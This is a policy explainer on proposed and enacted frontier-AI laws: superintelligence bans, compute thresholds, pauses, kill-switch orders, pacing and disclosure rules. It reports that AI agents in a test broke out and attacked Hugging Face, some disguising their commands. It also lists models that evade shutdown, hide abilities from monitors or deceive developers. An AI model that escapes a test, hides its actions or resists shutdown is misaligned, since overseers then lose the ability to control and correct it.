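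Supporters of the bill can reply that a ban has to take effect before superintelligence exists, so covering current models may be deliberate. Casar promised in September that the bill would "immediately halt" other dangerous capabilities, including AI's ability to develop new AI "instead of humans". Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned in November that forthcoming models could automate AI research and improve themselves beyond human capabilities, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Geoffrey Hinton has said Congress has "maybe a year" to act.

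This is a good argument for drawing the line early, but it doesn't justify every item on the list. Automated AI research could lead fairly directly to superintelligence, but a model that bluffs at cards is not much of a step towards it. A better list would require a trait to reach a stated level, or would require several traits together. The sponsors should also acknowledge more openly that the ban would halt systems companies already use, which is a much larger proposal than banning future ones.

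### Counting operations

A compute threshold avoids most of these arguments. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed banning the development of any AI system above an agreed amount of computing, so nobody would have to define superintelligence. S. 5493 also uses a threshold, but only for its pause, not for its permanent ban. According to Stan, its sponsors' summary defines advanced AI as a system trained on 10^25 or more operations.

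Anyone can estimate the number from two facts about the model. Developers train a language model on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to run the model, a multiplication and an addition. It then does about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. This gives a simple formula:

Operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

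Take a model with 1 trillion parameters (10^12) and 30 trillion training tokens (3 × 10^13):

6 × 10^12 × 3 × 10^13 = 1.8 × 10^26

A model trained with 1.8 × 10^26 operations is above the 10^26 threshold in California's SB 53 and the 2025 federal bill. If the developer uses half as many tokens, the total is 9 × 10^25 and the model falls below the threshold. Halving the data would usually make a model somewhat worse, but not by enough to justify moving it from strict regulation to none.

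Both models would be far above the threshold of 10^25 operations in S. 5493. A developer could keep a model with 1 trillion parameters below it by training on fewer than 1.7 trillion tokens, or by designing the model to use only some of its parameters for each token, as many large models do. The formula counts only the parameters used. If the model used 50 billion parameters for each token, training on all 30 trillion tokens would take about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold.

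Better algorithms weaken a threshold further, because they let a developer reach the same ability with less computing. If they halve the requirement each year, a model that needs 1.8 × 10^26 operations now would need 9 × 10^25 next year and would fall below a threshold of 10^25 in a little over four years. The law would then no longer cover the model, even though it would be just as dangerous.

A training threshold also doesn't count computing done after training. Writing one token takes about two operations per parameter, so a model with 1 trillion parameters uses about 2 × 10^19 operations to write 10 million tokens of reasoning about a hard problem. The extra reasoning may greatly improve the answer, but it adds nothing to the training total. The same is true of running many copies together, as in the Hugging Face attack.

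Distillation, which trains a small model on a larger model's answers, is the largest gap in a compute threshold. Training a small model with 10 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens takes 3 × 10^23 operations, less than 1/300 of the 10^26 threshold. If the law also counted the operations used to train the larger model, a simple homework tutor trained on a frontier model's answers would count as a frontier model too. Narrow scientific models have usually needed much less than 10^26 operations, so a threshold would not cover most of them, including any that could help design a weapon.

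A legislature can lower a statute's numerical threshold as methods improve. The 2025 federal bill would let the energy secretary propose a new definition of advanced AI by rule, with Congress's approval, according to Congress Docket. That keeps elected politicians in charge, but Congress might take longer to vote than developers take to release their next models. A lower threshold also covers more companies whose models pose little danger.

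Still, compute is the only one of these lines that a developer can calculate before training starts and an inspector can check against hardware records and electricity use. That makes a compute threshold useful for deciding which models the government should examine. It is much less suitable as the sole definition in a permanent criminal ban, because it would ban a cancer-research model above the threshold and allow a model below it that is better at hacking.

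### Vague laws and guilty minds

In the United States, a criminal law that is too vague violates the Constitution's guarantee of due process. A court can strike it down if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, or if it lets police and prosecutors decide for themselves whom to punish.

The Supreme Court applied this rule in *Johnson v. United States* (2015) to a sentencing law that covered crimes with a "serious potential risk" of injury. Judges had to imagine a typical version of each crime and then guess how risky it was. The Court found that this made the law too unpredictable. But it did not object to laws under which a jury judges the risk of what a defendant actually did.

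The phrase "could lead to" superintelligence is open to a similar challenge, because a judge would have to imagine how a present ability might contribute to a system that does not exist. The six named traits are safer, because a jury can hear evidence about whether a particular model hacks computers. Even "greatly accelerate" might survive a challenge, since criminal laws often use words of degree, but a compute threshold is safer than any of the traits.

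A defendant whose conduct the law clearly covers usually can't avoid liability by arguing that the law would be unclear for someone else. OpenAI would therefore have a weak case against the hacking trait. A start-up whose model sometimes gives misleading answers would have a better case against the deception trait.

British courts can't strike down an Act of Parliament for vagueness. They can interpret it narrowly or declare it incompatible with human rights law, but such a declaration leaves the Act in force until Parliament changes it. Sobel's bill could therefore survive with a definition that would be at risk in an American court.

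Courts are more forgiving of an unclear law if the prosecutor must also prove a guilty mind. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), a man had an unregistered rifle that could fire automatically. The Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to prove he knew it could do so, but not that he knew the law required him to register it. If Congress wrote an AI ban that required knowledge, prosecutors would similarly have to prove that an executive knew what the model could do, but not that the executive knew how the law classified it.

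Reason objects that the penalties in S. 5493 reach reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In American criminal law, recklessness usually means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Suppose a safety team warns an executive that a half-trained model will probably be able to break into company networks. The executive hopes the team is wrong and continues. The executive did not intend to build a hacking system, but a jury could find the decision reckless. An executive who never saw the risk would not be reckless, even if a more careful person would have seen it.

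How much the guilty-mind requirement protects developers depends on how the statute defines what it bans. Under a ban on superintelligence, a prosecutor would have to prove that someone recognized a serious chance of crossing a line that experts can't locate. Public statements might help prove this. Wang wrote in November that "superintelligence is arriving", and executives who say such things while training larger models will find it harder to deny that they saw the risk. Under a ban on the precursor traits, the requirement would protect developers much less, because companies routinely test their models for hacking and keep the results.

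It also discourages testing, because a developer that tests carefully produces evidence against itself, while one that tests little can plead ignorance. Courts partly address this by treating deliberate ignorance as knowledge if a person thought something highly probable and took steps to avoid confirming it. But it is hard to prove that a company avoided a test on purpose. A law that makes recklessness a crime should therefore also require testing, so that failing to test is itself an offense.

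### A ban on self-improvement alone

Casar's "skinny bill" would drop most of the list and concentrate on AI that improves AI. Recursive self-improvement is the trait most directly connected to superintelligence, and banning it would leave medical models and ordinary chatbots alone. Casar described recursive self-improvement as a central target of the full bill in a September press call, according to Common Dreams.

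Casar's explanation of the narrower bill leaves much unspecified. When the hosts of the podcast *Machine Gods* asked how such a ban would work, he pointed back to S. 5493. He also said that Congress could not let self-improvement continue unabated "until we have better control on the situation". That describes a pause more than a ban, and a pause would need a test for when control was good enough.

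The drafters would first have to decide how much human involvement makes the work ordinary research rather than self-improvement. Ganglani notes that automated hyperparameter search, in which software tries different training settings, is a weak form of self-improvement. Developers have done this for years. At the other extreme, an AI system chooses the research questions, designs the next model, trains it and deploys it without human approval. Current practice is between these extremes and moving towards full automation.

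One possible measure is the share of work that AI does, such as the proportion of code it writes. Companies can collect this number easily, but it doesn't show who makes the important decisions. A company where AI writes half the code may leave more of those decisions to AI than a company where it writes 95%.

Another measure is speed, but it would be hard to use. METR estimates that Anthropic's pace has doubled, with AI causing most of the increase. If AI caused just over half of the increase, the pace would have risen from 1 to almost 1.5 without it, so AI multiplied the pace by about 1.3. If AI caused the whole increase, it doubled the pace. A court asked whether AI had "greatly" accelerated research would reach very different answers depending on which figure it used. A developer's progress also depends on hardware and staff.

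A regulator could instead measure an AI system's independence by counting the steps from idea to finished model that it completes before a person has to approve something. This tracks the danger more closely, because a person who can refuse the next step can still stop the process. The law could bar any AI system from starting a large training run, or replacing the model it runs on, until a named employee has reviewed the plan. Prosecutors could check the company's records, and the employee would know exactly what the law required. But a tired employee might approve hundreds of plans a day without reading them.

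The British draft avoids some of this measurement, because its offence of automating AI research depends on the developer's goal. A prosecutor could rely on emails and business plans without proving how far the automation had got. But several laboratories already openly automate parts of their research, and a company could describe almost any amount of automation as help for its human staff. A court would still have to decide how much automation the developer was allowed to aim for.

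## What would start a statutory pause, and what would end it?

A pause needs definitions, as a ban does, and also rules for when it starts and ends. Its four parts are a trigger, the activity it stops, the exemptions, and an exit condition. Public debate is mostly about which activity to stop, but the exit condition matters at least as much, because a pause that nobody can end has the same effect as a ban.

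### A moratorium on data centers

Sanders introduced the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, S. 4214, on March 25, 2026. The moratorium would start when the bill became law, so no official would first have to find that AI had become dangerous.

From that day, nobody could start or continue building or upgrading an AI data center. The text published by the U.S. Senate covers two kinds of site. One is any site used to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill doesn't define. The other is any site with a capacity above 20 megawatts that either cools its hardware with liquid or can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers. Twenty megawatts would power a thousand racks at 20 kilowatts each. The largest AI sites now planned would draw a gigawatt or more, at least fifty times that total. A company could not avoid the bill by splitting a site into smaller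 neighboring buildings, because connected sites under common control count as one.

S. 4214 has no exemptions. Its 20-megawatt test applies whether or not a facility is used for AI, so it could stop a government laboratory from upgrading a liquid-cooled supercomputer used for weather research. The bill would limit the growth of computing power, but existing data centers could stay open and developers could go on training new models in them.

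To end the moratorium, Congress would have to pass one or more laws that ensure three things:

- The federal government reviews and approves AI products before release, so that they are safe and effective.
- Workers share in the economic gains, through policies that prevent job losses and spread the wealth of AI companies.
- New data centers do not raise electricity bills, worsen climate change or receive subsidies. They create union jobs, and the affected communities can reject them.

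One of these laws would also have to say expressly that the moratorium is over.

The bill's export provisions would also start immediately. The commerce secretary would have to prohibit exports of computing hardware for AI data centers, or for training or running AI at scale, to any country without comparable laws. The sponsors' summary, *Section by Section*, refers to advanced AI chips and computing hardware, but the bill's definition covers all semiconductors, computers, networking equipment and data storage destined for those uses. The ban would apply to almost every country on the first day, including close allies, since even the United States would not yet have passed the required laws. The sponsors say this would promote global coordination on AI safety. It would also make it harder for American companies to move their construction abroad.

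### The six-month pause of 2023

The findings in S. 4214 quote an open letter from March 2023, "Pause Giant AI Experiments", which proposed a much narrower pause. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter said the pause should be public and verifiable and include all key actors, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. More than 1,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

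A six-month minimum is far easier to understand than the exit condition in S. 4214. The activity a pause would cover is harder to identify, because developers don't know for certain how powerful a model will be until they have trained it.

No leading laboratory paused, and no government required one to. Musk announced a new AI developer, xAI, that July. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, still thinks a pause made little sense at the time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behavior, and he compares studying them to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. That is a reasonable point about alignment research, but governments could have used the six months to write rules.

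By July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies had signed an open letter to the US government. They asked it to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi) reproduces the text. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. The employees did not ask anyone to slow down yet, which helps to explain why both companies could support it.

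### An order against one developer

A pause can cover less than the whole industry. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the government stop one company's system after something went wrong. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill on July 23.

The U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would first give the Department of Homeland Security 90 days to write a rule requiring large AI companies to maintain the ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. The department would also have to consider requiring gentler options, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its abilities or moving customers to an earlier version. This is sensible because a sudden shutdown could harm a hospital or power company that relies on the model.

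The secretary could issue an emergency order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

- Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut a system down.
- A system does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage.
- A system conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
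- A system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Only the second kind requires damage, so the secretary could act before a catastrophe. But the last two kinds are very broad. AI models often do things their developers did not intend, and a secretary who wanted to punish a company could probably find a covered incident. The bill's main protection against this is that an order must be proportionate to the incident.

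The bill may not cover the Hugging Face attack. It excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a structured test when they broke out. The government could argue that a break-in at another company is no longer part of a test, but the wording leaves room for dispute. A second reason is that the bill applies to companies that sell access to a covered system, and the research model behind most of the attack was never for sale. The timing may explain these gaps, since the text on Lieu's website is dated July 13, eight days before OpenAI admitted responsibility.

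An order would have no end date, and the bill does not specify what a company must prove before it can restart its system. The company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours. The request would not suspend the order, and it would fail if the secretary did not answer within five days. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. The fine for disobeying the order would be up to $20 million a day. For a company with $500 million in yearly revenue, the smallest the bill covers, 25 days of maximum fines would equal a year's revenue.

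A renewable order, like the six-month emergency stop in the British draft, would be fairer.

### Slowing down without stopping

Pacing means limiting how fast AI capabilities grow while development continues. Amodei made the best-known case for it on September 12. He said AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He also worried that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as badly behaved as the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

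He proposed that each company admit outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits, and that governments then seek a global agreement. One possible limit is a checkpoint. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, a developer whose model reached a set level of capability would need evidence that it had specific safety properties before advancing or deploying it.

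Amodei's second essay, published on November 30, added a waiting period. Congress would bar developers from using a new frontier model to improve later ones for the first 60 to 90 days (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*). Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company also postponed pre-training its next generation of models from November to January, and will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress on security and alignment.

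Amodei does not want these measures to become a pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build it first, AI has great benefits, and he believes developers can build it safely. It is not clear how many of these objections he would keep under an international agreement. The findings in S. 4214 quote him as "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did too. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (thezvi), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asks him to say whether he would favor an indefinite pause that included everyone.

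*What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, published on September 28 by the research institute GovAI, also recommends limiting how fast AI capabilities grow. Its many authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper proposes safety requirements for continued development and a way to shut down high-stakes AI research experiments if necessary. It cites Anthropic's report in August that AI systems were completing 26% of the company's internal research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier, though Anthropic measured this itself. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

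In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* (Fist and Khan), two researchers at the Institute for Progress, a think tank that favors faster technological progress, take the employees' letter seriously but think the United States should prepare for pacing rather than begin it. Their follow-up, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues), finds good evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but less evidence on how much this would speed up AI or how dangerous it would be. If pacing became necessary, they would have the government first specify when automated research was likely to pose severe risks. A company that crossed that threshold would then have incentives to move people and computing from the riskiest research to safety work, or to spreading the benefits of existing AI.

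Fist and colleagues are not certain that pacing would do more good than harm. They therefore recommend only measures that would be worth taking even if the danger never arrived, such as more transparency about automated research and better technology for verifying agreements between rivals. This approach is cautious, but preparation alone would not slow AI development if the danger came sooner than expected.

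| Proposal | Trigger | What stops | What may continue | Exit condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 letter (voluntary, or by government order) | Immediate | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Work on weaker systems | At least six months |
| S. 4214 (introduced bill) | Enactment | Building and upgrading AI data centers | Use of existing data centers, including for training | Congress passes the listed laws and expressly ends the moratorium |
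| Order under the AI Kill Switch Act (introduced bill) | A covered incident | Whatever the secretary orders, up to a full shutdown | Other companies' systems | None stated |
| Amodei's waiting period (proposal) | Completion of each new frontier model | Using that model to improve later ones | Other uses of the model | 60 to 90 days |
| Institute for Progress's pacing (proposal) | Automated research crosses a risk threshold | Some of the riskiest research, through incentives | Safety work and wider use of existing AI | None stated |

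A speed limit also needs an agreed measure of speed. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, with an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (thezvi). Other data suggest slower progress. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports that the length of real research tasks AI can complete inside OpenAI with 80% reliability grew far more slowly from June to October than influential forecasts implied. Both findings could be right, because benchmarks are tidier than real work. But a regulator using one measure might order a company to slow down while a regulator using the other saw no reason to.

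The politics are also difficult. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported Amodei's September proposal, but Trump rejected it, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", and China dismissed it as Cold War thinking. Casar thinks the proposal does too little. He responded to the November essay by again calling for a ban on AI "too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

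### Does progress pile up during a pause?

Critics of pauses argue that capabilities would jump when a pause ended, because factories would keep making chips and researchers would keep having ideas while training was stopped, and developers would then use all that had accumulated.

The size of the jump depends on what the pause stops. Suppose a developer's hardware doubles each year, and better methods also double what it can do with the same hardware each year. Its effective computing power then quadruples each year, so after a two-year pause on training alone, its next model could use 16 times as much as its last. If the law froze its hardware instead, as S. 4214 roughly would, better methods would still quadruple its effective computing power over the two years. If the law also stopped research on those methods, there would be almost no jump.

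Without the pause, the developer would have reached the same factor of 16 by the same date. So the pause would remove the models in between without making AI more capable than it would otherwise have been. That would be a loss, because people learn to control powerful models partly by watching less powerful ones go wrong. Supporters can reply that companies would buy fewer chips if they could not use them, and that new methods are hard to perfect without large training runs to test them. A legislature could also lift the pause gradually, by allowing slightly larger training runs every few months, which would keep each step small and resolve most of the objection.

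Waiting periods have a similar weakness, because research continues with the previous model during the wait. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested Amodei's proposal in a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project, a research group. In that model, a 60-day wait after each frontier model delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and Anthropic's 14-day wait delayed it by 37. These numbers depend on the forecasting model, but they are far below the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped to gain. Häggström (2026) makes the same criticism in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculating that 14-day waits would add at most 84 days if six more generations of models separate self-improving AI from superhuman AI.

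Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, wants to pause progress on frontier algorithms until security and alignment are ready, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026). He also warns that if a company builds a very powerful model and then delays its release, someone may steal the model or the methods behind it. A thief would not observe the pause, which is a good reason to improve security first and to stop before training a dangerous model rather than after.

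### Exit conditions that nobody can meet

The moratorium in S. 4214 would be very hard to end on the bill's own terms, because no statute can ensure that AI displaces no workers or that a gigawatt data center has no effect on anyone's electricity bill. Even if Congress settled every question about AI safety, a dispute over union labor could keep the moratorium in place.

The list does not legally bind Congress, though. Congress could end the moratorium with a one-sentence law that met none of the conditions, just as it could repeal a permanent ban, and either law would usually need 60 votes in the Senate. S. 4214 is therefore close to a ban on new data centers with a list of reasons for lifting it.

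Its supporters could defend this as leverage. AI companies want to build data centers, so a moratorium would force them to lobby for safety laws instead of against them. That is plausible for a requirement that AI products be approved before release, which Congress knows how to write as a single law, but less plausible for a guarantee against job losses, which lobbying could not deliver.

The pause in S. 5493 would end once a new department has working rules, which is an achievable condition. A checkpoint such as Amodei's would tie the end of a pause more directly to safety, provided that someone other than the developer judges the evidence. Anthropic's own delay doesn't meet that condition because, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out, the company set both the original date and the new one, and it alone decides when its security is good enough. Anthropic's outside evaluators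 could help if they had the right to publish their findings.

### Dates that come too soon

A fixed end date avoids these arguments about evidence and makes the cost of a pause easy to predict. But safety research may not produce results by then, and in that case the pause will mostly have given competitors more time.

Experts disagree widely about how long would be enough. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years. Since the American lead over China is much shorter than that, he would pause AI research now and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it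 could without losing. When the pause ended would therefore depend on diplomacy as well as science, and China could end it by refusing to negotiate.

If experts can't agree on whether safety needs one year or ten, a legislature has little basis for choosing a final date. It could instead set a review date and name an independent body that could extend the pause for another fixed period, as long as it published its reasons. Pauses have been extended before. Bird-flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in 2012 that lasted about a year. The drafters would still have to decide what happens if the body deadlocks. If the pause then lapses by default, a developer only has to create enough doubt to cause a deadlock, but letting it continue by default could turn it into a ban.

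### Harmless uses

A moratorium on building data centers would affect far more than dangerous research, because data centers also run the AI that people already use. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* argues that current AI could support years of innovation and growth even if frontier development stopped today, but only with more data centers. The AI Futures Project still expects rapid economic growth under its plan, which would have the United States and China pause frontier research together for a couple of years. A construction moratorium would give up much of that growth and would not stop the research.

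The Institute for Progress regards broad bans on new data centers as the kind of badly reasoned policy that a public backlash might produce. It wants policy to restrict only development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm, and to avoid slowing the spread of existing AI. S. 4214 meets neither criterion. Its sponsors would answer that they are also worried about electricity bills, jobs and the climate, and that even harmless AI, such as a hospital's chatbot, uses electricity. The bill's breadth makes sense for those purposes, but it makes the bill a poor tool against catastrophic harm.

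One practical advantage of pausing construction is that a gigawatt building site is much easier to find than a training run. Congress could still pause construction while protecting ordinary uses by exempting data centers that only run existing models. But the chips that run models can usually train them too, so inspectors would have to keep checking what each site was doing long after construction ended.

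## How do disclosure, audit and approval laws work?

Disclosure, audit and approval laws let frontier AI development continue under conditions. Under an audit law, an outside auditor checks a developer's safety plans and how well the developer follows them. American states have so far relied mainly on disclosure. The European Union also requires developers to reduce the risks they find, and several bills in Congress would add audits and approval.

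### California holds companies to their own promises

Gov. Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047. By then, as Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted, new bills in several states put more weight on transparency and less on liability, partly because of the controversy over SB 1047.

SB 53 has two tiers of duties. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report before releasing it, covering matters such as the model's intended uses. Developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year must also publish a safety framework explaining how they test for and reduce catastrophic risk, protect a model's weights and manage internal use. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks they see in internal use, normally every three months.

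The law doesn't specify how safe a model must be, but it requires a large developer to follow its own framework, which makes a voluntary promise legally binding. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking this rule by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods, and that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

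The dispute points to an incentive to write vague frameworks, because they are much harder to break than precise and demanding ones. If California starts to impose fines, lawyers will probably advise their clients to promise less. SB 53 limits this a little by requiring large developers to publish any material change to their frameworks, with reasons, within 30 days, so the public could at least see when a company weakens its commitments.

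An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but the legislature removed that requirement. Only the attorney general can seek the fines, and without audits, the attorney general depends on what companies report and what their employees reveal. The law protects employees from retaliation if they report a catastrophic danger.

The rules on reporting incidents are narrower than they first appear. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it leads to death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the statute defines such a risk by a very high threshold. The last category is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

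The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so only the last category could apply. Some of the agents disguised their commands, and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking rather than deception, so the attorney general could argue that it does. Still, it is odd that the duty to report agents breaking into another company depends on whether they also disguised their commands.

### New York drops its ban on unreasonable risk

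The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was much stronger than SB 53. It would have barred large developers from releasing a frontier model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The attorney general could have sued before anyone was hurt. Fines would have gone up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

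Gov. Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislative leaders agreed to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53. The legislature passed the amendments in early 2026, removing the ban on unreasonably risky releases, cutting the maximum fines by 90% and narrowing the definition of an incident. The original definition covered a model acting autonomously in ways no user had requested, if this was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The Hugging Face attack would easily have met that definition.

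Removing the ban from the RAISE Act matters most when a developer is honest but careless. Suppose a company publishes a plan to release a model that can help a novice make a pathogen, protected only by a filter that testers can bypass in an afternoon. If the company describes the filter accurately and follows its plan, it may have done everything the amended act requires. The attorney general could have asked a court to find the risk unreasonable under the original act.

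The amended act does improve on California's law in one respect, by requiring developers to report incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days. It also sets up an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so nobody has enforced it yet.

Illinois has enacted a third state law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the other two because all three cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a consensus on publishing such frameworks. The White House does not share that consensus and in February 2026 called a similar Utah bill "unfixable", and the bill died in the state Senate after clearing a House committee without dissent, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

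### The European duty to reduce risk

The EU AI Act applies to any developer that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the developer is based. These developers must keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold based on its capabilities, which allows it to cover some distilled models that a test based only on compute would miss.

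Developers of these models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and mitigate systemic risks. They must also protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The duty to mitigate is the main difference from the American state laws. A developer breaks European law if it finds a serious risk and describes it accurately but does nothing to reduce it.

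The act leaves the details to a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Under the code, a developer decides in advance how much risk it will accept and does not go ahead with a model whose risk exceeds that level. Most leading Western developers signed the code. Meta refused, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies with the act. Like SB 53, the code lets each developer set its own limit, but the Commission can judge whether that limit is adequate.

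The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026, a year after they took effect. It can demand documents, test a model itself and require a developer to reduce a risk. If that fails, it can restrict the model or have it withdrawn from the European market, though it would usually do this after the model's release.

| Law | Who has the heaviest duties | Deadline for reporting incidents | Maximum fine | In effect |
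|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (enacted) | Developers with a model above 10^26 operations and more than $500 million in revenue | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | $1 million per violation | January 1, 2026 |
| RAISE Act as amended (enacted) | Much the same developers | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act (enacted) | Developers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater | Duties from August 2, 2025, fines from August 2, 2026 |

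A developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue could owe the EU $1.5 billion, but California's maximum for a single violation is about $1 million, or roughly ten minutes of that revenue. California's fines would add up over repeated violations, and an executive may fear bad publicity more than the fine, but the amount of a single fine would not persuade anyone to delay a profitable model.

### Federal bills, from testing to licensing

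None of the federal proposals is law, and those already introduced will lapse when the current Congress ends. The stronger proposals would give the government more power to stop a model.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938, would mainly require developers to submit their models for testing. Hawley introduced it in September 2025 with Sen. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat. Developers would have to give the Energy Department a model's code, training data and weights on request. They would have to take part in the testing program before deploying a model, but the bill sets no standard the model must meet, so a developer could apparently cooperate fully, receive an alarming result and release the model anyway. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) nevertheless describes the bill as requiring approval before deployment, with a fine of $1 million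 a day for developers that deploy without complying.

Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, called the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI". That phrase fits what the bill could lead to better than what the bill itself would do. Within 360 days the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, which could include licensing. The department would also study whether AI could reach superintelligence and could recommend nationalization as a way to prevent or manage it. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* welcomes this as evidence that the sponsors take superintelligence seriously. The bill would use testing to find out what regulation should look like, which is a sensible response to uncertainty if Congress acts on the results.

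The FRONTIER Act followed an earlier discussion draft, the 269-page Great American AI Act, which Reps. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released in June 2026. The draft combined rules for frontier developers with provisions on research, education and cybersecurity. It would also have written into law the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that evaluates AI models, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

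Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, argues in *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) that the draft was the best federal framework so far but would do more harm than good as written because it overrode so many state laws. The sponsors then split the draft into smaller bills because, as one bill, it could have gone to as many as eight House committees (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

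The safety rules went into the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which three Republicans and three Democrats introduced on July 23. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would publish information about them, write plans for severe risks, report incidents and submit to review by independent verification organizations. A new under secretary of commerce would license those organizations. The under secretary would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for the safety plans, according to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. These requirements would reduce the incentive to write vague promises, because a company could no longer choose how little its plan covered.

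The bill also defines an incident better than California's law does. According to the sponsors' summary, loss of control and theft of a model's weights both count, whether or not anyone is hurt. The June draft had also dropped the requirement of actual harm, but it left out cases where a model deceives its developer, as FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* pointed out. The July bill restored them.

Trahan published an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act on November 19. It would let stronger state laws stand, expand incident reporting, and add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement. Obernolte has not signed on. A week later Trahan had not published the revised text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Hashim and colleagues, who compared the three main proposals on December 4, found the revised act the least prescriptive because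 it sets no binding federal safety standards. Officials would decide what a safety plan must contain but not how safe a model must be, though they could still block a dangerous model.

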